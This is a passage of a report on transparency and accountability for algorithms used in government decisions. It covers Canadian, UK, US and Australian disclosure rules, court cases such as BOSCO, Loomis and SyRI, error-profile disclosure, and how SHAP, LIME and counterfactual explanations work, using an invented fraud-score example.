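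Each answer carries points. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine the level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the assessment deducts 15% from its risk score. This deduction would move a system at 55% from Level III to Level II.

The visa system was rated Level II, which means moderate and reversible effects. IRCC therefore had to arrange a peer review, document its consultations, conduct quarterly reviews and basic bias tests, let officers override the system, and give applicants recourse.

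The level also affects what an applicant can learn. In the directive's original version, a department with a Level I system could explain common results on a web page. At Level II, it had to explain a refusal to anyone who asked. At Levels III and IV, it had to send the explanation with the refusal, and a human had to make the final decision. Amendments in 2023 specified more of what an explanation must include, such as the system's role, the criteria it applied to the person's data, and the main factors behind the decision.

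A difference of a few points on a questionnaire can thus decide whether a refused person gets an explanation without asking for one, and the department answers the questions about its own system. In the visa assessment, IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the system only sorts applications and makes favorable findings. That reasonably describes the software's formal powers, but it leaves out the effect of waiting. The system can influence how long people wait by moving simple applications ahead, and the wait matters a great deal to someone who wants her parents with her when her baby is born.

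The peer review did document useful technical information. Canada's National Research Council, a federal research body, reported that the model was a decision tree, praised its transparency, and endorsed retraining it every three months. It also recommended trying more complex models, such as random forests and neural networks. IRCC kept the decision tree because the alternatives would have been harder to explain.

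Choosing an interpretable model seems to have helped few people outside the department, however. According to Das and colleagues, the assessment gives little detail on which features the model uses, how it defines the complexity tiers, or how a tier affects processing. IRCC also withholds the rules and the system's analysis from officers to keep the system from influencing their judgment, so an officer's refusal letter cannot explain what the triage did.

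### Public registers and privacy policies

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing one tool to the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact with the public directly. The first part of a record describes in plain language what the tool does and why the authority uses it. The second gives the owner and supplier, the tool's role in the decision, the model and data, and the known risks. The government first published the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. An applicant cannot sue a department for failing to publish a record, because only government policy requires one.

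In the United States, federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI every year since an executive order of December 2020, which Congress later backed with a statute. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs. The entries describe each use briefly and include little about how the system reaches its results.

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person's rights or safety. The agency must test it before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system, unless their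 chief AI officer granted a waiver.

Because of the words "principal basis", an agency could argue that a risk score is only one of several things an official considers, and then treat the system as outside the rules. Canada's directive is harder to avoid this way because it covers systems that merely support a decision. The 2025 memorandum also dropped its 2024 predecessor's requirement that agencies notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. People who don't know that a model was involved are unlikely to appeal on that ground.

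Australia's requirement is less demanding but applies more widely. Under a 2024 amendment to its Privacy Act, an organization must say in its privacy policy if it uses a computer program and personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. The requirement also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making such decisions. The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or contribute to.

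Because the amendment refers to computer programs rather than AI, it covers the hand-coded benefits rules that probably fall outside the EU's AI Act. But it requires disclosure only of general categories of data and decisions. A welfare agency could comply by stating that it uses income and household data in automated decisions about payment rates. That would usefully tell a recipient that software was involved, but not how it used her income.

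### Making "explainable" testable in a contract

Governments buy much of their software, and a contract can demand more than any of these schemes. A tender that asks only for an "explainable" system leaves the supplier to decide what that means. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* that the buyer specify what the system must explain, to whom, and at what stage. The buyer can then make some features mandatory, award points for better ones when comparing bids, and set tests the system must pass before the buyer accepts it.

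Suppose a city wants to buy a model that flags benefit claims for investigation. The contract could require the caseworker's screen to show, for each flagged claim, the three inputs that raised its score most, with their values and the database each came from. Before the city accepts the system, testers could replace the top input in each of 100 old claims with a typical value and run the model again. If more than a handful of the scores didn't fall, the explanations would be wrong and the supplier would have to fix them.

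A second test could follow Abbasi and colleagues, who recommend trying realistic scenarios with representative users. The city could give caseworkers flagged claims, a few with planted errors such as another person's income, and see whether they notice the errors. A supplier might pass the first test with an accurate screen that no caseworker can use, and the second test would reveal that problem.

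The contract can also fill the gap in Article 12 by listing what the log must contain. Abbasi and colleagues list inputs, outputs, the rationale for the decision, the model version, and who did what. They give an example clause that lets officials override any recommendation and requires the system to log both the recommendation and the final decision. To test the log, the city could pick 20 entries and try to reproduce each score from the recorded inputs and model version. It could also require the supplier to keep entries until the deadline for appeals has passed.

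These tests apply to the version the supplier delivers. IRCC's model is retrained every three months, so a test from January might be weak evidence about a decision in June. The contract would have to require approval and repeat testing for every update. This costs money, and a small municipality may have neither the staff to run the tests nor the bargaining power to insist on them. The proposal by Abbasi and colleagues is also conceptual, and they leave how well it works in practice to later research.

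Contracts will matter most when an authority adapts a general product. If a city turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for assessing benefit claims, the AI Act will treat the city as the provider, and the city will have to write the technical file. The 2026 law requires the original supplier to share documentation and known failures and to give access for testing. But the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A city that doesn't negotiate access before signing could therefore have to document a model it knows almost nothing about.

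### What the schemes have produced

Where published records could be compared with the systems in use, the records covered only a small share. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across the central government and found 5% of them in the national algorithm register, where listing was then voluntary.

UK departments were slow to register their systems even after registration became mandatory. In November 2024, The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a system since the standard became mandatory that February. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records. There was no complete list of tools to compare that count with, but 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in 2023 already used AI.

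In April 2024, researchers compiled a register of about 300 uses of AI and automation in Canada's federal government. At the time, departments had published only 18 impact assessments. Many of the 300 uses may have been exempt, because the directive excludes older systems and those that play no part in decisions about people, but outsiders could not tell which. The government published its own register, with more than 400 systems, in November 2025.

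The US inventories cover far more systems than Canada's disclosures, but in less detail. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. In an earlier audit, it found that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate inventories. Some entries lacked basic facts, such as whether the system was already in use.

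Even a full record may not help the people it concerns. Das and colleagues compared IRCC's assessment and the peer review with what visa applicants discussed online. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, used software to group them by topic, and read the roughly 5% that dealt specifically with visitor visas.

The assessment contained no answers to the questions applicants raised as they tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One asked whether 1,500 Canadian dollars was enough for a four-hour layover, because a friend who had reported having that much was refused a transit visa for insufficient funds. Others asked whether a US visa would speed up their applications, or compared the official processing time with other people's waits to predict their own.

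Das and colleagues conclude that IRCC's documents work more as institutional reporting than as a way for the public to understand the system. They identify three mismatches between the documents and applicants' experience. Applicants cannot see the logic that the department calls interpretable. Applicants also believe that nationality and place of application affect their treatment, but the assessment covers bias testing mainly for gender. Finally, they experience delay as a serious harm, but the assessment barely considers it.

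The evidence for the applicants' side is limited because people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and those with a refusal or a long wait have more reason to post. The triage system also doesn't refuse anyone, so the question about the layover was about an officer's judgment. Even a perfect account of the algorithm would not have answered it, though a better refusal letter might have.

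The finding about the documents is stronger, because anyone can check it by reading them. IRCC states that it has procedures for testing bias, fixing poor data and logging overrides, but repeatedly notes that the material isn't public. An outsider can confirm that the department says it has these procedures, but not that its testing was any good. This is a serious weakness because the same answers can lower the score. The peer review partly remedies it, since experts outside the department looked at the model, but they concentrated on the modeling rather than on how officers decide.

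### Why the gaps remain

Agencies and lawmakers give several reasons for missing or thin records, including the burden of compliance. The European Parliament and Council justified the 2026 delay partly by saying this burden was "heavier than expected," and the simplified forms are meant to reduce it. The burden is real for a small supplier that has to assemble years of test reports. It is a less convincing excuse for leaving out a paragraph on which data a model uses, since the developers must already know this.

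Security is another reason for withholding information. The UK standard allows exemptions where publication would harm interests such as national security or crime prevention, and the EU will keep entries for law enforcement and migration systems in a non-public part of its database. Some authorities fear that people who know a fraud model's criteria will learn to evade it, and suppliers may claim trade secrets. These concerns affect how much detail to publish, but they don't explain why an authority would fail to keep a record for its own auditors.

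The hardest gap to close may be uncertainty about which systems the requirements cover. Since 2018, IRCC has also used a tool called Chinook, which condenses visa files into a simplified view so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on the summaries instead of reading the applications, and that they send out generic refusals from templates. IRCC replies that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. IRCC may well be right, but the way Chinook presented the file to the officer could matter more to a refused applicant than the decision tree that sorted it, and the published assessment of the triage system doesn't cover Chinook.

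## Can an agency keep its algorithm secret?

An agency that has good records of its algorithm may still refuse to release them, citing trade secrets or copyright, the risk of hacking, or the fear that people who know the criteria will "game" the system.

Judges have generally accepted that these risks can be real but have disagreed about what an agency may withhold because of them. Spain's highest court ordered the government to hand over source code. A Dutch court struck down the law behind a secret fraud-detection system, while a Wisconsin court allowed the use of a score calculated by a secret method in criminal sentencing, as long as the judge received written warnings about it.

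### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity, the *bono social*. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), the judgment of Spain's highest court in the BOSCO case, puts the discount at 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. Eligibility depends mainly on an income limit, which rises with household size and can rise further for circumstances such as disability, single parenthood or gender violence. Large families and pensioners on the minimum pension qualify at any income.

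People apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a web application that the energy ministry launched in November 2017. BOSCO checks the details against government records and shows the company whether the applicant meets the requirements. The company must follow the result. BOSCO gives a reason only when it cannot complete the check, so a household found ineligible doesn't learn which requirement it failed.

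The government had expected 2.5 million people to receive the discount, but Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting it. Civio, a Madrid nonprofit that monitors public institutions, blamed the shortfall on both the complicated procedure and the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* adds that companies had rejected more than half a million applications. These figures don't measure how often BOSCO was wrong, because many people never applied and some applicants were ineligible.

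However, Civio found that BOSCO refused the discount to some widows who were entitled to it and required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not demand.

On September 17, 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, the results of its tests, its source code and any other documents showing how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that reviews such refusals. The ministry then argued that source code was not public information, and that releasing it would endanger national security and personal data and let others copy the program.

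In February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument because the ministry had barely explained it. The Council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which it considered protected intellectual property. Civio received a "functional analysis," which describes what the program does and how, and test cases, which list the situations an applicant might be in and how the program should respond to each. Civio went to court to get the code.

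Two courts ruled against Civio. The first, in December 2021, thought that the documents already showed how BOSCO worked and that anyone could check a refusal against the law, whatever the software had done. It also relied on a report by an official whose unit ran the software. The official wrote that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw nobody else knew about and use it to reach records of applicants' disabilities or experience of gender violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe.

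The Audiencia Nacional, which heard the appeal, agreed in April 2024. The dangers it listed included an intruder using the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

### Why the court ordered disclosure

On September 11, 2025, the Tribunal Supremo overturned both rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. Spain's transparency law lists interests that can justify withholding information, including public security and intellectual property. But an authority that relies on one of them must weigh it against the public interest in disclosure and show that secrecy is proportionate in the particular case. The lower courts had found a risk but had not weighed it against the public interest.

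Civio had argued that BOSCO could not be under copyright, because Spanish law excludes regulations and official acts from copyright and the program was in effect a regulation. The court disagreed, and regarded BOSCO as a tool for applying regulations and its code as a work that belonged to the state. However, copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment. That reason carries little weight when a government writes a program for public use because the law requires it to, and has no market to protect. The court added that the ministry could limit the risk of copying by forbidding Civio to pass on the code or use it for other purposes, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality.

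The court accepted the finding that disclosure increases security risks. But the Cryptologic Centre had said this about all source code, so if that risk alone justified secrecy, no agency would ever have to release its code. The law does not make security an absolute bar to disclosure. The code also contained no applicants' personal data, and the program did a narrow job that the government's own lawyers had called merely auxiliary.

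The court also thought disclosure could improve security. Developers who know that outsiders will read their code have a reason to take more care, and those outsiders may find flaws early. The court cited Radar COVID, the contact-tracing app whose code Spain had published during the pandemic. This is a reasonable point, but giving code confidentially to one organization lets fewer attackers and fewer reviewers see it than publishing it does.

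The court weighed the case for secrecy against the number of people an error could affect. If a programmer misreads the rule on widows' pensions, the software repeats the mistake for every widow who applies, which the court called a multiplier effect. Because BOSCO did not give reasons, the people it wrongly refused had little chance of noticing that others had the same problem.

The court therefore rejected the view that the functional analysis was enough. Suppose the analysis correctly states that the income limit is higher for single parents, but a programmer has typed "more than one child" where the rule says "at least one." The analysis would not show the error, and the test cases would reveal it only if someone had tested a single parent with one child. Someone reading the code could find it by comparing one line with the regulation.

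This advantage is greatest for a rule-based system such as BOSCO, because its code is supposed to translate the law. For a learned model there may be no legal text to compare with the weights.

After the ruling, Civio wrote that the decision now applies to any algorithm that public administrations use and that affects citizens. That goes further than the judgment, which holds that transparency may sometimes require access to source code. Civio's case was stronger because the state had written BOSCO itself, the software decided eligibility without an official, and it served people at risk of energy poverty. The court also noted that no independent authority supervised such systems. If a private company owned the program, or an official reviewed each result, a court could rule differently.

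### What happened to the code

The judgment came seven years after the request. In its management report for 2025, Civio said that it was still waiting for the code at the end of that year, and it made enforcing the ruling one of its goals for 2026.

There is no sign that the government has since complied. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, which collects the documents from the lawsuit, includes the functional analysis and the test cases but not the source code. Civio's English news list had no announcement that the code had been delivered as of the end of August 2026, but this is weak evidence because the latest item was nine months old. Nobody outside the government appears to have reported any finding from the code, and the errors with widows and large families became known in 2019 without it.

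Legal scholars have mostly treated the ruling as important. Wisner Glusko, in *The Impact of the Bosco Case*, calls it a turning point. Susana de la Sierra, in *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* (El Derecho, August 2026), calls it a "compass" for the control of automated government but describes the legal framework behind it as imperfect.

She points out that the case was not about any particular household being refused the discount. The electricity company takes the final step of applying or withholding the discount, so BOSCO's result is legally a preparatory act, and a refused applicant has to complain under consumer law rather than sue the ministry in an administrative court. Even if the code proves that BOSCO wrongly refused thousands of widows, each may still have to bring her own complaint, and many may not know they can.

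A more fundamental criticism is that the court treated BOSCO as a mere tool. In 2020, five years before the judgment, the Spanish administrative lawyer Andrés Boix Palop argued that an algorithm that determines official decisions works like a regulation and should be subject to the same safeguards. The government would then have to publish it before using it. Because the court rejected the comparison, citizens have to request each program separately, and an agency can contest each request. Civio spent seven years on BOSCO, so probably few people will manage this.

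The comparison between code and regulations is limited because much of a program's code handles tasks such as logging in and storing files, not policy choices. An agency could reasonably publish the code that decides eligibility and withhold the code that checks passwords. Civio had asked for the decision-making code alone as a fallback, but the court granted its main request and did not have to consider how such a division would work.

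Confidentiality could also make Civio's victory less useful. If the ministry makes Civio promise not to circulate the code, Civio might find an error and be unable to publish the lines that prove it. The court offered confidentiality only as one possible precaution, and a narrower condition, such as a ban on commercial use, would fit the purpose of the ruling better.

### When a private company owns the software

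The Spanish court could give copyright little weight because the state owned BOSCO. A vendor that owns the software has its own commercial interest, and the agency itself may never have seen the code. American judges have taken different approaches to this problem.

The school district in Houston, Texas, evaluated teachers with software from SAS, a private company. The software estimated each teacher's effect on students' test scores, and teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the district. The teachers' union sued, and in May 2017 a federal judge let its due process claim proceed to trial.

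The judge reasoned that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, so they could lose their jobs because of a mistake nobody could detect. Known mistakes were also difficult to correct, because each score depended on comparisons with other teachers. Fixing one teacher's data could change everyone else's result, and the district was unwilling to rerun the analysis.

The judge did not order SAS to reveal its trade secrets. He wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy of relying on it, so the district might have to stop using the score to dismiss teachers. The two sides settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

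In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court was more willing to accept secrecy. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after the judge consulted a report from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not disclose how the tool weighed the factors. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated his right to be sentenced based on accurate information.

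The court held that a judge could consider the score if it did not determine the sentence. It noted that Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it required any future report containing a COMPAS score to include written warnings to judges that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

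Warnings of this kind are easy to add and better than nothing, but it is unclear how a judge should use them. A judge who reads that scores may be less reliable for Black defendants doesn't learn whether a particular defendant's score is too high, or by how much. Checking the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. Loomis could confirm that the tool had his age right, but he could not find out how much his age had counted against him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

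The two rulings differ partly because the decision-makers used the scores differently. Houston could dismiss a teacher because of the score, while the judge in Loomis was supposed to treat the risk score as one consideration among several. Relying on that distinction requires evidence of how the judge actually used the score, and a judge may not know how much a "high risk" label influenced the sentence.

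Other courts have been less willing to let a vendor's secrecy excuse an agency. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal held that a police force had to consider whether its face-recognition software was biased, even if the supplier kept details of it confidential. Under the CJEU's 2025 ruling, a trade secret likewise does not automatically bar an explanation.

### What lawsuits revealed in Idaho and Arkansas

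Disclosure matters most when the hidden system is wrong. Two American lawsuits over care for people with disabilities show the kind of mistakes that secrecy or complexity can hide.

Idaho used a formula to set the budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who received care at home or in the community. When many budgets fell sharply, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on behalf of what became a class of about 4,000 people, and a federal court made the state disclose the formula.

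The plaintiffs' experts found that the state had built the budget formula from unreliable historical records. According to the ACLU, officials had discarded about two-thirds of the records because of errors and gaps, and fitted the formula to the rest. The people in the remaining records were not necessarily typical of everyone whose budget the formula would set. In 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their benefits, in violation of due process.

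In 2016, Arkansas introduced a tool that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a number of hours of home care. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented people who had lost hours, discovered during the litigation that the software did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy. The Verge reported in 2018 that the cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours.

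In Idaho the formula itself was unsound, so even a program that implemented it correctly would have produced bad budgets. In Arkansas the vendor made an error translating the method into software. A description of the intended method could not have revealed that error, which supports the Spanish court's view that a functional explanation may not be enough.

Neither tool was technically sophisticated. A statistician could analyze Idaho's formula, and a person could work through Arkansas's sorting rules by hand, but the affected people needed lawyers, experts and a court to get the tools examined. The rulings also differed in kind. A state judge struck down the Arkansas rule in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change, not because the software contained errors.

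These cases show that a trade secret claim is poor evidence that the secret is worth protecting. We can't use them to estimate how often secret systems are defective, because people sue when something seems badly wrong, and lawsuits that uncover no defects attract less attention.

### The fear that people will game the system

In the gaming argument for secrecy, the agency fears the people it makes decisions about, rather than hackers or competitors. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as strategic behavior that is bad for society and gets people favorable outcomes they don't merit. This excludes people who learn the rules and then become eligible, or who use them to avoid an unjustified refusal.

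People can game a system only if they can change a factor it uses without changing what the agency cares about. Most of BOSCO's criteria don't allow this. The income limits are already in published regulations, but BOSCO takes incomes from official records, and someone who earns less in order to qualify really is poorer.

A fraud model is more vulnerable to gaming. Suppose a city suspects that some claimants don't live at the address they give, and its model flags homes that use very little water. A claimant who learned this could leave a tap running, and the model would miss some false claims. If the model also used the claimant's age, publishing that would not create the same problem, because claimants can't change their age.

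The Dutch government used the gaming argument to defend SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined personal data from different public bodies, such as records of work, benefits, taxes and debts. The system used a risk model to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Authorities ran it in particular neighborhoods, typically poorer ones. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators, arguing that citizens could adapt their behavior to them.

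Civil rights groups sued, and on February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate and important aim, but it could not establish what SyRI did. The claimants said it might learn patterns from data. The state denied this but had given the court no objective information to check it against.

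The law also did not require the authorities to tell people that SyRI had produced a risk report about them. Those people therefore could not defend themselves against a mistaken report, and nobody could check whether the system was simply treating poor or immigrant neighborhoods as suspicious. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the state did not appeal.

The judgment does not mean that agencies must publish every fraud indicator. The fear of gaming justified keeping the model from potential cheats, but the state had kept it from nearly everyone, including the judges. A judge can inspect an indicator in private without helping anyone game it.

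Another Dutch ruling required much more openness about AERIUS, a program for which gaming was a smaller concern. AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature areas, and authorities used its results to decide on permits. Opponents of several permits objected that they could not check the calculations.

In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for most administrative cases, warned that a program like AERIUS could become a black box and put people who challenge a decision at a disadvantage. It held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time, and without waiting for a request.

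The last requirement would have saved Civio years. Publishing assumptions can also be more useful than publishing code. A neighbor who objects to a pig farm may want to know what emissions AERIUS assumes for each animal and how it models the wind, and would have trouble finding either in the source files. However, publishing assumptions would not reveal a coding error like the one in Arkansas. An agency can publish its assumptions and let experts inspect the code when there is reason to suspect that it doesn't match them.

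### Using error rates to decide what to disclose

The courts in these cases had no general method for deciding when to be suspicious of a claim of secrecy, and Cofone and Strandburg propose one. They start from the principal-agent problem in economics, which arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal) but has interests of its own. For example, a homeowner who cannot inspect the roof has to trust the roofer, who may be tempted to use cheaper tiles.

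Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the agency as its agent. An agency might choose a model because it is cheap to run or saves money by refusing people who qualify, and secrecy would help hide such choices. The agency's claims that disclosure would enable gaming or reveal trade secrets may still be true, but Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should accept them at face value and that the agency should not decide alone what to release.

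The next step is to examine the system's "error profile", which shows how its errors are distributed across groups of people and can separate kinds of error, such as wrongly refusing someone and wrongly paying someone. An agency can publish these error rates without revealing the rule that produced them, so they are of little use to a competitor who wants to copy the system or an applicant who wants to exploit it.

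The following figures are invented. They describe a program that has decided 10,000 benefit applications, for each of which auditors have established the correct answer.

| Applicants (invented figures) | Eligible | Wrongly refused | Ineligible | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widowed | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 1,000 | 20 (2%) |
| All others | 4,000 | 600 (15%) | 4,000 | 80 (2%) |
| Total | 5,000 | 1,000 (20%) | 5,000 | 100 (2%) |

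The program gets 8,900 of the 10,000 cases right, so the agency could truthfully advertise 89% accuracy. But the program refuses one in five eligible people and accepts only one in 50 ineligible people. These errors save the agency money, since it withholds 1,000 payments it owes and makes only 100 it doesn't owe. Widowed applicants are also much more likely than others to be refused a benefit they are entitled to.

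Under the proposal, a strong imbalance between types of error, or a strong disparity between groups, creates a presumption in favor of further disclosure. The agency then has to justify the imbalance or disparity. It might show, for example, that widowed applicants' pension records reach the database late and that it pays these applicants in full a week later. If it has no good explanation, it would have to disclose more, perhaps starting with how the program treats survivors' pensions. A court or regulator could order disclosure in stages and stop when it finds the cause.

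The profile is a reason to investigate rather than proof of wrongdoing, because groups can have different error rates for innocent reasons, such as less complete records. Cofone and Strandburg see this as an advantage over using the same statistics as evidence of illegal discrimination, because an agency that can explain the pattern doesn't lose a case over it.

The main practical difficulty is finding out which decisions were wrong. For BOSCO, auditors could take a random sample of applications and apply the income rules by hand. With a fraud model, an agency usually learns the truth only about the people it investigates, so it would also have to investigate a random sample of those the model did not flag. For child protection, experts may disagree about whether a family needed an investigation. An agency could also hide a problem by choosing convenient categories. For instance, the agency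 in the example might show no disparity if it reported errors only by region.

The last part of the proposal is to give different information to different audiences. Applicants can use information to correct a mistake, to become eligible or to cheat. The wider public needs to know how well the agency is doing its job, while a competitor might copy the system or improve on it. Cofone and Strandburg think agencies can usually disclose key design parameters and the characteristics of the training data, even when there is a real risk of gaming or copying. Agencies might share more sensitive material only with some audiences or through an intermediary.

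In the invented case, a refused widow could receive the income figure the program used for her and the limit it applied. The public could see the error profile and the eligibility rules, and an auditor could read the source code under a duty of confidentiality. This arrangement would protect a vendor's secrets reasonably well, but it depends on an independent auditor who can read the code.

A similar arrangement might have answered some of the objections to SyRI. The Dutch state could have published error rates and let an independent expert inspect the indicators in confidence. The inspection would have shown whether the system learned from data, without revealing to the public how to avoid being flagged. But a person whom SyRI had wrongly flagged still couldn't have corrected her records unless she knew about the report and which records had counted against her.

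## Can a technique show why a learned model gave its answer?

Full access to a learned model with hundreds of trees or millions of weights doesn't show an auditor why it flagged a particular person. Researchers have therefore developed post hoc explanations. After a model produces an output, these describe how it reached that output. Many of these methods change the inputs, run the model again and summarize how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

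An invented fraud-risk model illustrates what such a summary contains and leaves out. The model has two yes/no inputs, and the city investigates anyone who scores above 50.

| Recent move | Irregular income | Score (invented) | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | No |
| Yes | No | 20 | No |
| No | Yes | 20 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 70 | Yes |

Eva has moved recently and has an irregular income, so she scores 70. Each fact alone adds 10 points, but together they add 60. Most of her score comes from the combination, and there is no obvious way to divide that part between the two facts.

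### Dividing the score between the inputs

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. SHAP, a widely used method introduced in 2017, applies this rule to models by treating the inputs as the contributors and the score as what they produced together.

The calculation starts from a comparison case, here a claimant with neither characteristic, who scores 10. It then adds Eva's characteristics one at a time and records how much each raises the score. Adding the move first raises the score from 10 to 20, a gain of 10 points. Adding it second, after irregular income, raises the score from 20 to 70, a gain of 50. The Shapley value is the average gain over all possible orders, which is (10 + 50)/2 = 30 points for the move. It is also 30 points for irregular income. Together they add up to 60, the difference between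 Eva's score and the comparison score.

For a model with d inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that does not contain i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Eva's values and the others have the comparison values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

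Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- the shares add up to the total;
- inputs that play interchangeable roles get equal shares;
- an input that never changes the score gets nothing;
- if two scores are added together, each input's shares are added too.

This proof gives the method much of its authority, but it doesn't determine which comparison case to use. Suppose the city compares Eva with someone who also moved recently but has a regular income and scores 20. Since both have moved, the move now gets 0 points and irregular income gets all 50, even though the model, Eva's file and the decision haven't changed.

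Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar two-input case in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that both answers are valid because they answer different questions. The 30/30 split explains why Eva scored higher than a claimant with neither characteristic, and the 0/50 split explains why she scored higher than other people who had moved.

In practice, SHAP software often averages over a sample of people. Suppose the sample contains 50 claimants with neither characteristic, 40 who have only the recent move and 10 who have only the irregular income. Eva's move then gets 20 points and her income 35. If a new housing development brings more recent movers into the sample, the split will change again. A letter telling Eva that her income contributed 35 points would therefore be hard to interpret unless it also described the sample.

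Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of groups doubles with every input. With 126 variables, as many as the Allegheny tool has, there are about 10^38 groups. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a random sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that work only for certain kinds of model, such as decision trees.

### Finding what would have changed the decision

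A counterfactual explanation would tell Eva what change in her case would have kept the city from investigating her. Without the recent move, or without the irregular income, she would have scored 20. Either change is enough, so there are two equally good counterfactuals.

In theory, a counterfactual is the smallest change that reverses the decision. Finding it can require a very large search, so software usually accepts a change that reverses the decision even if it may not be the smallest. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a common program called DiCE. Its random version replaces one value in the person's record with a value from someone else's. If no single replacement works, it tries two at once, then three, and reports the first success. Whether Eva was told about her move or her income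 would therefore depend on chance.

| Explanation | What Eva learns | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with a claimant who has neither characteristic | Move 30 points, income 30 points | Without either one, she would have scored 20, not 40 |
| Shapley values, compared with a recent mover | Move 0 points, income 50 points | Without the move, the city would not have investigated her |
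| Counterfactual about the move | Without the move, she would have scored 20 | A regular income would have had the same effect |
| Counterfactual about income | With a regular income, she would have scored 20 | Not having moved would have had the same effect |

These differences matter if the city's data are wrong. Suppose Eva has lived at the same address for ten years and the recent move is a clerical error. The counterfactual about the move would show her that correcting the record would end the investigation. If the city told her that the move had contributed 0 points, she might not bother to correct it.

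Eva can't learn from any of the four explanations whether the law allows the city to treat a recent move as a ground for suspicion. The arithmetic would be the same if the first input were her nationality. She also can't learn from them why the model gives the combination such a high score, or whether people with both characteristics commit more fraud.

### Fitting a simpler model around one case

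LIME, a method from 2016, explains a single output of a complex model by building a simple model that imitates the complex one on similar cases. As *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes, the software creates many altered versions of a person's record and runs each one through the complex model to get a score. It then fits a linear formula to those scores, counting the records most like the original more heavily. The weights in this formula are the explanation.

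If all four possible records in Eva's model count equally, the best linear formula adds 30 points for each characteristic. It predicts scores of 0, 30, 30 and 60, while the actual scores are 10, 20, 20 and 70. If the software leaves out the record least like Eva's, the one with neither characteristic, the formula adds 50 points for each. It then matches the other three scores exactly but predicts −30 for a claimant with neither characteristic, whose actual score is 10.

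The explanation thus depends on how large a neighborhood the software considers, and there is no single correct size. A linear formula also gives each characteristic a fixed effect, so it cannot show Eva that the combination raised her score. Software can calculate SHAP by fitting a formula in a similar way, choosing the weights so that the result equals the Shapley values.

### Why explanations disagree

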